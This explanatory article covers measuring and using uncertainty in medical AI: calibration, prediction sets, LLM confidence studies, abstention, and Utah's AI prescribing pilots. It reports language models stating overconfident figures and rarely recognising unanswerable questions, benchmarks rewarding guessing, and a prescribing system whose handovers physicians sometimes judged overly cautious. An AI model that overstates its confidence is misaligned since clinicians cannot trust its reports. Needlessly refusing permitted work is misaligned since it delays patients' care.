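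The analyst repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds that reasonable doctors and patients might hold, and plots the results as a curve. For the blood test, the curve is above both simple policies only at thresholds between 1.7% and 25%, which are the probabilities of disease after a negative and a positive result. Outside that range the test cannot change the decision, because even patients with a negative result should be treated if the threshold is below 1.7%, and even those with a positive result should not be if it is above 25%.

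The method also penalises some errors that do not change how patients are ranked. Suppose a model estimates everyone's risk at half its true value. It still ranks patients correctly, but at a 10% treatment threshold, people whose true risk is between 10% and 20% go untreated. This lowers the model's net benefit, and a badly calibrated model can do worse than treating everybody or nobody.

However, decision curves do not show which threshold is right. If one model is better at a threshold of 5% and another at 20%, the choice between them depends on how patients weigh the harms. The basic formula also leaves out the harm of obtaining the model's inputs. This omission matters little for a blood test, but a model that needs a CT scan for every patient must add enough net benefit to outweigh the harm of the scans.

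## How does a system measure its own uncertainty, and can the figure be trusted?

A system can express its uncertainty as a probability, as the amount of disagreement between several models, or as a list of diagnoses it can't exclude. To find out whether such a figure can be trusted, someone has to compare it with what turned out to be true for many patients. Models trained on patient records can do well in this comparison when the new patients resemble those in the records. Language models do less well, and they fail most clearly when a question has no correct answer.

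### Measuring calibration

The comparison usually starts with a calibration curve. An analyst sorts patients into groups with similar stated probabilities, then plots the share of each group who had the disease against the average probability stated for that group. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on a diagonal line. The invented model in this table would miss the line at both ends:

| Patients | Probability stated by the model | Patients who had the disease |
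|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 25 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 100 | 90% | 75 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the stated and observed rates, weighted by the size of each group. The gaps here are 15, 0 and 15 percentage points, so the ECE is 10 points, usually written as 0.10. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the result depends on how the analyst forms the groups. A model can also bring its ECE close to zero by giving everybody the average rate, here 50% for all 300 patients.

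The Brier score doesn't reward that trick. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. A patient given 90% adds 0.01 to the total if she has the disease and 0.81 if she doesn't. Lower scores are better. The invented model scores 0.223, the correct probabilities would score 0.208, and giving every patient 50% would score 0.250. The score depends on both calibration and how well the model separates sick patients from healthy ones, so a bad score doesn't show which one is poor.

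The calibration slope and intercept describe the shape of the error. The analyst takes patients with known outcomes and fits the equation:

log-odds of disease = intercept + slope × log-odds stated by the model

When a line is fitted to true log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) against predicted log-odds, a calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the predicted probabilities are too extreme. If the slope is 1, an intercept above 0 means they are too low overall. The invented model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5. It gives its lowest group odds of 1 to 9 when the true odds are 1 to 3. The logarithm of 3 is half the logarithm of 9, so the true log-odds are half the predicted log-odds.

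These measures can disagree. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* compared two language models on blistering diseases of the mouth. Claude had the better Brier score (0.047 against 0.056), but Gemini had the much better ECE (0.083 against 0.251). The slope did not help in choosing between them, because Claude separated some of the diseases almost perfectly, which made the estimates of its slope unstable.

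A model can rank patients well and still state wrong probabilities. Analysts measure ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher figure than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The invented model's AUROC is 0.72, and it would still be 0.72 if the model gave the correct 25%, 50% and 75%, because the order of the patients would not change. Models often rank well but state wrong probabilities when they have learned chance patterns from too few patients, which makes their probabilities too extreme, or when they move to a hospital where the disease is rarer, which makes them too high.

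Wrong probabilities matter most near a treatment threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20%, which means the benefit of treating someone with the disease is four times the harm of treating someone without it. For the 100 patients given 10%, the model predicts 40 units of benefit and 90 of harm from treatment, so its advice is to treat nobody. But 25 of them have the disease, so treating all 100 would bring 100 units of benefit and 75 of harm, and the right decision is to treat. Wrong probabilities can also lead to overtreatment. If a harsh treatment has a threshold of 80%, the model's advice is to treat patients given 90%, although only 75% of them have the disease.

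### Recalibration

The easiest remedy is to keep the model and correct its output. The developer fits the equation for slope and intercept to patients whose outcomes are known and who were not used to train the model, then uses it to adjust every later probability. For the invented model, this changes 10% to 25% and 90% to 75%. Developers of neural networks often use a version called temperature scaling, which adjusts only the slope. A more flexible method, isotonic regression, fits a rising staircase instead of a smooth curve, but it needs more patients because it can fit steps to chance variation.

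Sometimes only the intercept is wrong. Suppose a model is calibrated on the patients in Roy and colleagues' review, 30% of whom had a lung clot, and is then used on Kline and colleagues' patients, 6.9% of whom did. If nothing else differs, the developer has to divide all the model's odds by 5.8. A patient whose probability of a clot the model puts at 20% really has a probability of about 4%, which is below the 10% treatment threshold.

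Recalibration leaves the ranking of patients practically unchanged, so a model that can't tell sick patients from healthy ones still can't afterwards. It also corrects the probability only on average across patients given the same figure, so the probability may still be too high for men and too low for women, for example. The correction can also stop working as patients and clinical practice change.

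### Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

Even a calibrated probability of 20% does not show whether the model learned from thousands of similar patients or from none. To estimate the uncertainty that comes from limited evidence, called epistemic uncertainty, developers have the system produce a range of answers.

In an ensemble, the developer trains the same kind of neural network many times, starting each copy with different random values for its adjustable weights. The software runs a new patient through all the copies, takes the average as its estimate, and uses the spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Results of 18%, 19%, 20%, 21% and 22% from five networks and results of 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40% both average 20%, but the second average deserves much less trust because the spread is wider.

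A Bayesian neural network is a single network in which each weight has a range of plausible values. It is unrelated to the belief networks of early diagnostic programs. The software draws a value for every weight, calculates the probability, repeats this many times and measures how much the results vary. Fan (2025) notes in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI* that such networks need a lot of computing and often have to be trained from scratch, while ensembles take a lot of computing to train and are slow to run. Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that needs less computing, repeats the prediction on one ordinary network with random parts switched off each time.

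The weakness of all these methods is that the model copies may give similar estimates because they share the same data and design. In the ovarian tumour models of Barreñada and colleagues, a patient's estimate varied far more when the modelling choices changed than when only the training sample did. An ensemble of models with the same design would miss most of that variation.

### A comparison of implicit and explicit priors

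Distance-aware models base their uncertainty on how far a patient is from the patients in the training data. One example is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). Its final layer treats similar patients' risks as related, and the relation weakens as the distance between patients grows. The earlier layers can stretch or shrink these distances only to a limited extent, so an unusual patient still stands out at the final layer. For a patient unlike any in the training data, the model's uncertainty grows and its estimate returns to the average rate.

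Such an assumption, made before the model sees any data, is called a prior. SNGP has an explicit prior about how risk relates to distance. Ensembles and ordinary Bayesian networks have only an implicit one, because their developers make assumptions about the weights, and those assumptions affect predictions indirectly.

*Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters. The study used records of 7,664 men with prostate cancer from an American screening trial, 7.0% of whom died of the disease within 13 years of diagnosis. An ensemble of 500 networks, a Bayesian network and an SNGP each used 34 items, such as the tumour's stage and the first treatment, to estimate a man's probability of dying of the disease.

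The SNGP, the ensemble and the Bayesian network were equivalent by the usual measures, each with an AUROC of about 0.86 and an ECE of 0.011. The team then sorted the men by each model's epistemic uncertainty. The SNGP's predictions were worse where its uncertainty was higher, as they should be. The other two models' predictions were better where their uncertainty was higher, so a doctor who relied on those uncertainty figures would have distrusted the better predictions.

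To find out why, Blattmann and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the amount of data varied in one direction and the amount of chance in the other. The SNGP's uncertainty was high where data were scarce. The uncertainty from the other two mostly followed the amount of chance, so it mixed up aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Blattmann and colleagues suggest that training hardly penalises small changes in log-odds when a probability is close to 0 or 100%, so the copies' log-odds can diverge there. By their approximate formula, the variance of the log-odds is about 25 times as large at a probability of 1% as at 50%, even if the model has seen equally many patients of both kinds.

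The result is a reason not to treat good calibration as proof that a model can detect when its predictions are unreliable. It is weaker evidence that SNGP is the best remedy, since the study covered one disease and one trial and did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. Moving an estimate towards the average rate can also mislead. In this trial, the estimate for a very unusual man would move towards 7%, which looks reassuring unless the software also shows its uncertainty.

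### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns any model's probabilities into a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

Suppose a hospital uses the common version of the method and wants the set to contain the true diagnosis for 80% of patients with chest pain. It takes nine earlier patients whose diagnosis is now known and whose data was not used to train the model, and looks up the probability the model gave to each patient's true diagnosis. From highest to lowest, the probabilities are 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%. To find the cut-off, the hospital adds one to the number of patients, multiplies by the target rate and rounds up, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth probability is 30%, so the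 set for each new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

If a new patient has probabilities of 50% for angina, 35% for reflux, 10% for muscle pain and 5% for a lung clot, the set contains angina and reflux. A patient with an 85% probability of angina gets a set containing only angina. A larger set means more uncertainty, although this version can also produce an empty set when many diagnoses are about equally likely.

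If the new patient comes from the same population as the nine, her figure is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. The set contains her true diagnosis if her figure is in one of the first eight places, and the chance of that is at least 80%. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, although a poor model needs larger sets to reach the same rate.

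The 80% is an average over both new patients and the choice of earlier patients. With only nine earlier patients, a hospital's actual rate could easily be 70% or 90%. With 1,000, it would usually be within about 2.5 points of 80%.

The average can also hide a subgroup with a much lower rate. Suppose the target is 90%, and 100 of every 1,000 patients are over 80 years old. If the set contains the truth for 94% of the younger patients but only 54% of the older ones, the overall rate is still 90%. The hospital can restore the guarantee within each age group by choosing a separate cut-off for each, but it then needs enough earlier patients in every group. Without further assumptions about how patients resemble each other, no method can guarantee the rate for every individual and still give usefully small sets. The guarantee also lapses if new patients differ from the earlier ones.

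A prediction set does not account for harm either. The set for the patient with chest pain left out a lung clot, which had a 5% probability. With the illustrative figures for the CT scan, testing for a clot is worthwhile when its probability is above about 2.5%. A doctor who considered only the diagnoses in the set would not order a scan that the patient should have.

### Three kinds of confidence in language models

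A language model has no built-in probability for a disease, so researchers have to obtain a figure indirectly. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. They can also use the probability the model calculates for each token (a small piece of text) it writes, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Or they can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

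All three usually measure confidence in an answer, but a treatment decision also depends on how likely the other diagnoses are. If a model is 90% confident that a patient has reflux, the doctor still has to know how much of the other 10% the model assigns to angina or a clot.

Each method has drawbacks. Stated confidence is the most practical, according to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), because it works without access to the model's internals, but it is poorly calibrated unless developers train the model for it. Token probabilities become less reliable after developers train a model on human preferences, and companies do not always provide them. Repeated answers require more computation, and a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times. If the answers are free text, the software also has to work out which ones mean the same thing.

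The confidence a model states can differ widely from the confidence calculated from its token probabilities. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on questions whose correct option had been replaced. LLaMA-3-8B, a small model, stated an average confidence of 97%, while its token probabilities averaged 28%. GPT-4o's two figures were close, at 86% and 88%, but it was right only 38% of the time, so agreement between the figures does not mean that either is correct.

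*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence a model states with how often its repeated answers agree. Four models each answered 94 ultrasound cases 20 times. For Gemini 3 Pro, the confidence stated in the first reply barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53), but the share of replies that agreed did so fairly well (0.79). The two measures differed little for the other three models. The study also tested a combined score, which multiplies an answer's share of the 20 replies by its average stated confidence. An answer given in 12 of the 20 replies with an average confidence of 80% would score 48. The combined score beat the confidence stated in the first reply for every model except Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With only 94 cases, the margins of error are wide, and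 generating 20 replies takes far more time and computing than generating one.

Changing the prompt seems to help less. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested small models that answer questions about medical images and found that no prompting strategy consistently improved calibration. Asking the models to reason step by step had little or no effect.

Training may be part of the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses gets a higher score. They also looked at the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none included calibration.

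### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Confidence is only useful if it is lower when the answer is wrong. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025, JMIR Medical Informatics) tested this on 12 models, using 655 questions from licensing examinations in five specialties. Each question was asked in its original wording and two rephrasings, making 1,965 in total. The models had to divide 100% among the four possible answers.

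The reported gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 64.4% confidence when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong, and both figures varied by about 15 points from question to question. No cut-off could separate right answers from wrong ones well. The study's tables also show gaps outside the reported range. Llama-3-70B had a gap of 5.9 points, and four of the 12 models were more confident when they were wrong. Weaker models also tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B answered 46% of the questions correctly but averaged about 75% confidence.

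All of those models are now old. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and five newer models on 2,000 examination questions from 20 specialties. The ECE ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, and was 0.063 for GPT-5. Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration, as Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy (90.4%) but fifth in calibration. The average ECE also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, though with 100 questions per specialty some of this difference may be chance.

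A model's calibration also seems to depend on how researchers ask for its confidence. GPT-4o was underconfident when it had to divide 100% among four options, with an average confidence of 63% and an accuracy of 74%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked it for a single confidence figure on a different set of questions, and it was overconfident, with a confidence of 91% and an accuracy of 78%. A calibration result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and question type.

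### When there is no right answer

GPT-5 was close to calibrated on ordinary questions in the study by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, answering 82.8% of 500 questions correctly with an average confidence of 80.9%. The team then replaced the correct option in each question with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose one of the wrong answers 80.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o.

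This test is a little unfair, because the questions contained enough information and lacked only the right option. Picking the nearest alternative is a different mistake from inventing a diagnosis. GPT-5's average confidence also fell to 69%, which signalled a problem that its choice of answer did not reveal. It gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 18.6% of cases, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

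The same weakness appears in a newer model. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 1,373 examination questions, 277 of which had no correct ordinary option. Some of those 277 were about an organ that does not exist. The model was right 82.7% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 97.3%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.146. About 178 of its 237 mistakes were on the 277 questions with no correct ordinary option. On the rest, it was right 94.6% of the time, much closer to its stated confidence. When "I don't know or cannot answer" was the correct choice, it chose that option only 8.6% of the time.

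The study's main subject was Jev, a model that writes no text and returns a probability for each option. Its developer trained it to make those probabilities match observed frequencies. This worked fairly well on the examination questions, where its ECE was 0.063. Jev was less accurate than GPT-6 Sol overall, but both were right about 94% of the time on the half of their answers in which they were most confident. On 915 difficult diagnostic cases, Jev's calibration was no better than GPT-6 Sol's, and its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones poorly (AUROC 0.65, against 0.77 for GPT-6 Sol). About a quarter of the answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 90% were wrong. Jev also failed to identify most unanswerable questions, despite its training for calibration.

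Good average figures can hide failures in ordinary clinical cases. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, on 45 invented cases in which a patient's poor memory could come from Alzheimer's disease or depression. The model was right in 93.5% of the trials that had a correct answer, and its confidence fell when information was missing, as it should. But doctors would most want advice when the evidence is mixed, and the model did much worse in one such group. When the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer's disease but some of it pointed to depression, the model was right 44% of the time with a confidence of 73%. That group had only nine trials, based on three cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

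The 2025 finding that confidence is almost the same for right and wrong answers no longer holds for the best models. On the examination questions, GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.80 for separating right from wrong answers. The model was still overconfident, with average confidence 8 to 16 points above its accuracy on all four of the study's benchmarks. The failure to recognise unanswerable questions also remains.

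Nearly all this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, but real cases don't come with a list of possible answers. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite a result for an older model, o1, which solved 61.9% of a set of difficult cases when it could choose from four diagnoses, but only 31.1% when it had to name the diagnosis itself. Calibration measured on multiple-choice questions may not hold when a model has to make a diagnosis without options.

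### Training a model to recognise missing evidence

In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to recognise when a diagnosis is uncertain. Their system, ConfiDx, names the most likely diagnosis, judges whether the patient's notes contain enough evidence to confirm it, and explains what is missing. A case counts as uncertain if the notes do not meet the official criteria for the disease. ConfiDx does not give a probability.

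The team took hospital notes on heart, liver and hormonal diseases and marked the evidence for each criterion, mostly with the help of language models. They made uncertain cases by hiding part of the evidence in half of the notes, and experts checked that this did not change the diagnosis. They trained four open language models on about 17,000 of these notes to diagnose, explain the diagnosis, and recognise and explain uncertainty.

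Training raised the models' accuracy in recognising uncertainty from at most 5.7% to between 59% and 66%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would score far higher than 5.7%, so the measure probably also requires the right diagnosis. Accuracy averaged 47% on diseases not seen in training and 50% on notes from another hospital. Diagnosis remained weak, with an accuracy of 26% to 29% on the unseen diseases.

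Zhou and colleagues also compared ConfiDx with large commercial models on 20 published case reports. When every model received the true diagnosis and its criteria, ConfiDx recognised whether the evidence was sufficient in 80% to 90% of cases, compared with 45% to 65% for the commercial models. Twenty cases are too few for an exact comparison, and newer models have since replaced the commercial ones tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

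The test most relevant to patients involved medical experts and 200 cases of the unseen diseases. The experts gave their diagnosis, ConfiDx received it and produced its own output, and the experts then reconsidered. With this help they recognised uncertainty 10.7% better and explained it 26.3% better, but their diagnostic accuracy did not improve substantially.

That last result is surprising, because the experts were much more likely to be wrong when ConfiDx disagreed with them. They were wrong in 28 of the 42 cases where it disagreed (67%) and in 10 of the 158 where it agreed (6%). A doctor who rechecked every disagreement would have found most of the errors, but would still have had to work out the right diagnosis.

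The study also leaves open whether ConfiDx recognises uncertainty that arises naturally, because nobody asked about a symptom or because findings contradict each other, rather than because a researcher deleted evidence. Official criteria are also a demanding standard for treatment decisions. A child with signs of a serious bacterial infection needs antibiotics well before the notes could meet those criteria, so ConfiDx's label of "uncertain" shows the doctor what to look for next but not whether to wait.

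## When should a system decline to decide and hand the case to a person?

A system should decline to decide when a clinician would probably do better on the case, and by enough to justify the clinician's time and the patient's wait. The simplest form of this, which developers call abstention, is to decline whenever the system's confidence is below a cut-off. This works only if low confidence reliably indicates a likely mistake, and if the person who receives the case has the time and information to decide it well.

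### A cut-off for 1,000 cases

Suppose software must judge whether each of 1,000 patients has a disease, and its confidence is well calibrated. If it answers every case, it makes 110 mistakes. The hospital can instead set a confidence cut-off and have clinicians decide every case below it. Clinicians make mistakes too, and in this invented example the cases that are hard for the software are also harder for them.

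| Confidence cut-off | Cases the software answers | Its mistakes | Its error rate | Clinicians' mistakes on the rest | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 110 | 11.0% | 0 | 110 |
| 70% | 900 | 72 | 8.0% | 20 | 92 |
| 85% | 700 | 32 | 4.6% | 44 | 76 |
| 95% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 71 | 79 |
| Clinicians decide all | 0 | 0 | – | 87 | 87 |

Coverage is the share of cases the software answers itself. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate on those cases against coverage. Here, the error rate falls from 11% at full coverage to 2% at 40% coverage. If the software's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the curve would be flat at 11%, and abstaining would add to clinicians' work without lowering that rate.

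The curve alone can't show where to put the cut-off, because the software's error rate keeps falling as the cut-off rises. The total number of mistakes is lowest at a cut-off of 85%. Raising it to 95% sends another 300 cases to clinicians, who make 27 mistakes on them, where the software would have made 24.

For treatment decisions, the hospital also has to weigh the harm of each mistake, which in the lung-clot example is 9 units for an untreated clot and 1 for an unnecessary treatment. Suppose a handover does half a unit of harm on average, including harm from the delay and from the clinicians' own mistakes. If the probability of a clot is p, the expected harm is 9p units from withholding treatment and 1 − p from giving it. The software should hand over the case when both figures are above 0.5, which happens when p is between 5.6% and 50%.

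An 85% confidence cut-off would instead send cases with probabilities between 15% and 85% to a clinician. A patient with a 12% probability of a clot would get an automatic "no clot" at 88% confidence, although 12% is above the 10% treatment threshold. Another patient with a 70% probability would have to wait for a clinician, although treatment is clearly the better choice. A cut-off based on expected harm avoids both errors.

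### Abstaining on one finding at a time

A chest X-ray can be clear about one finding and unclear about another, so software can abstain on each finding separately. It might report that there is no fluid around the lungs but leave possible pneumonia to the radiologist. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, describes a study in *Scientific Reports* that tested this approach on four findings. For each finding, the software calculated the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. It abstained when the entropy exceeded a limit, which the researchers set either once for all findings or separately for each.

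When the software kept 70% of findings and abstained on the rest, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose by 7 to 9 percentage points, and the balanced error fell by 25% to 36%. The benefit persisted when the researchers tested models on X-rays from a different collection. Judging by these figures, the balanced error was roughly a quarter before abstention and still close to a fifth afterwards. The results cover only the findings the software kept, so they exclude any mistakes radiologists would make on the rest.

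The software may save less work than 70% coverage suggests. If it abstains on each of the four findings in 30% of X-rays, independently of the other findings, a radiologist will have to check at least one finding on 76% of X-rays. If the abstentions all fall on the same X-rays, that share is 30%.

### Learning to defer

A confidence cut-off does not account for whether the clinician would do better. In learning to defer, which David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed in 2018, the system also estimates how likely the clinician is to be right about the case. It hands over the case only if the clinician's expected advantage is large enough to justify the handover. To train such a system, developers need past cases that include both the clinician's answer and the correct one.

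In the example of 1,000 patients, the software's confidence is between 70% and 85% for 200. It would make 40 mistakes on these patients, and clinicians would make 24. Suppose half of the 200 have a sign that a doctor can feel but the software has no record of. Clinicians make 2 mistakes on those 100 patients and 22 on the others, while the software makes 20 on each half. The best policy is to hand over only the patients with the sign, which reduces the total from 76 mistakes to 74 and gives clinicians 100 fewer cases to decide.

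Dvijotham and colleagues tested a deferral system called CoDoC on archived cases in 2023. It takes an existing model's score and learns, for each range of scores, whether the model or the clinicians were right more often. Compared with the usual reading by two specialists, it reduced false alarms by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% on British breast-screening data, without missing more cancers. Archived readings can't show how well specialists would do if they saw only the cases the software left to them.

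The method's weak point is its estimate of the clinician's accuracy. The estimate may be based on experienced radiologists when the person on duty is a trainee. It is also hard to update, because clinicians no longer decide the cases the software decides, and the hospital can't measure their accuracy on those cases.

### When abstention does not protect patients

No cut-off removes mistakes that the system makes with high confidence. Suppose 20 more of the software's 400 most confident answers are wrong, because those patients have a disease that was missing from the training data. The error rate is then 7.4% at 70% coverage and still 7.0% at 40%, so the stricter cut-off hardly helps. Real systems have this problem. On difficult diagnostic cases, a 90% cut-off would still have left Jev wrong about a quarter of the time.

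Hard cases may also cluster in one group of patients. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients belong to a group with few examples in the training data. At the 85% cut-off, the software might hand over 120 of them (60%) but only 180 of the other 800 (22.5%). If clinicians have a waiting list, most of the smaller group has to wait. The patients in that group whom the software keeps may be even worse off. If it makes 12 mistakes on these 80 patients and 20 on the 620 it keeps from the larger group, its error rates are 15% and 3.2%, but the hospital sees only the overall rate of 4.6%. As with prediction sets, a separate cut-off for each group can help, but here it means even more handovers for the smaller group.

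*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) cites a Google tool for skin lesions whose performance varied with skin colour. It also lists alert fatigue as an obstacle for a widely used program that predicts sepsis. Alert fatigue occurs when staff receive so many warnings that they stop paying attention.

Overloading clinicians can cancel the benefit of abstention. The 300 cases below the 85% cut-off would take 30 hours to review at six minutes each, and probably longer, because they are the hard ones. If the clinicians had to rush and their mistakes doubled from 44 to 88, the total would be 120, more than the 110 the software would make on its own. The right cut-off therefore depends on how many clinicians are available. Clinicians may also accept the software's suggestion too readily, which would make their review a weaker safeguard than it appears.

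Fixed rules can catch some cases that a confidence figure misses. For example, a hospital can bar the software from making decisions about certain drugs, even when its confidence figure is high.

### Which cases Utah's prescribing systems must hand over

Utah's two best-known prescribing pilots rely heavily on fixed rules. The state can temporarily suspend particular regulations so that a company can test an AI product. In one pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. In the other, Nolla Health has used AI to issue new prescriptions for acne since October 2026.

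The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how a renewal works. The patient proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photograph with pharmacy records, asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness, and applies clinical guidelines. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. It must pass the case to a physician if:

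- pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule;
- the case falls outside the guidelines or the information conflicts;
- the patient may have complications from the drug;
- the case is more complex than a preset safety threshold allows, for which the agreement gives no number;
- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician.

If the software can't match the patient to the prescription, it rejects the request and gives an email address for technical support. It abstains without referring the case to a clinician, so a patient who is running out of tablets has to find one themselves.

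In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, would come off the list. Before renewing an anticoagulant such as apixaban, the software would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also need current laboratory results on file. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the office's earlier argument that the risk was limited, partly because the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

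Nolla's software has a narrower task. It can prescribe treatments that go on the skin for adults with mild to moderate acne, who answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, clinicians take over when a patient is not improving or needs any other kind of drug. Patients check in weekly, which gives the software a chance to detect a poor response. A wrong acne cream will usually do much less harm than a wrong anticoagulant, but the software has to choose a new treatment without relying on a doctor's earlier choice.

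### How physician review loosens

Both companies start by having a physician check every prescription before the patient receives it, then reduce the checks in stages. The Nolla column is based on the company's account in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| Physician review | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
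| Before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Every case, after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Sample only | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

Nolla can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions, no patient has a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing. These targets are sensible, but 100 patients are too few to show that the system is safe. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. If none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the risk could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%.

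Monthly samples are better for tracking the error rate than for catching individual mistakes. If software issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were seriously wrong, a physician who checked a random 10% would miss all five about 59% of the time. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but by then the patient has already taken the drug. Random samples are still essential, because physicians would otherwise never see the mistakes that the software made confidently and no patient reported.

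### Doctronic's first results

Doctronic has published results from its first five months, when physicians still reviewed every request. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* explains that the software handed the other 28% to physicians for reasons such as complications or the need for new laboratory tests. Physicians considered 69% of these handovers appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

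At these rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals out of every 1,000 requests and hand the other 280 to a physician. Physicians would question about 65 of the renewals, and about 87 of the handovers would be unnecessary. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, says the company can tune the system to approve more. If the tuning removed only the unnecessary handovers, coverage would rise from 72% to about 81%. A looser cut-off would probably also let through some of the 193 requests that needed a physician.

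When the first physician questioned a renewal, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. That standard is lenient if only objections were reviewed, because the second physician could then reverse an objection but not an approval. Which figure counts as agreement also matters in practice, since 97% would meet Nolla's target of 95% and 91% would not.

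The evidence is also limited because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. The company's physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If that information omitted a patient's kidney disease, a physician could wrongly agree with the software's decision.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's analyses rated the risk to the patient no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in cases where the software and physicians had disagreed. Outside testers had found ways a hostile user might exploit the system, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Nolla apparently has not yet published results from its pilot. Its chief medical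 adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

### Supporters and critics

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which they had learned of only after the state made the agreement (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state declined, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That answers the concern about the first phase but not about the later ones, when the patient may get the drug before any physician has seen the case. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, and says board members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

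The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects to treating prescription renewals as low-risk paperwork. A renewal may depend on whether the patient's condition has changed, a blood test is overdue or a newly added drug interacts with the old one. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Legal responsibility is also in dispute. Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be held liable for malpractice, and in May the state's AI office proposed removing that clause. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm its AI causes.

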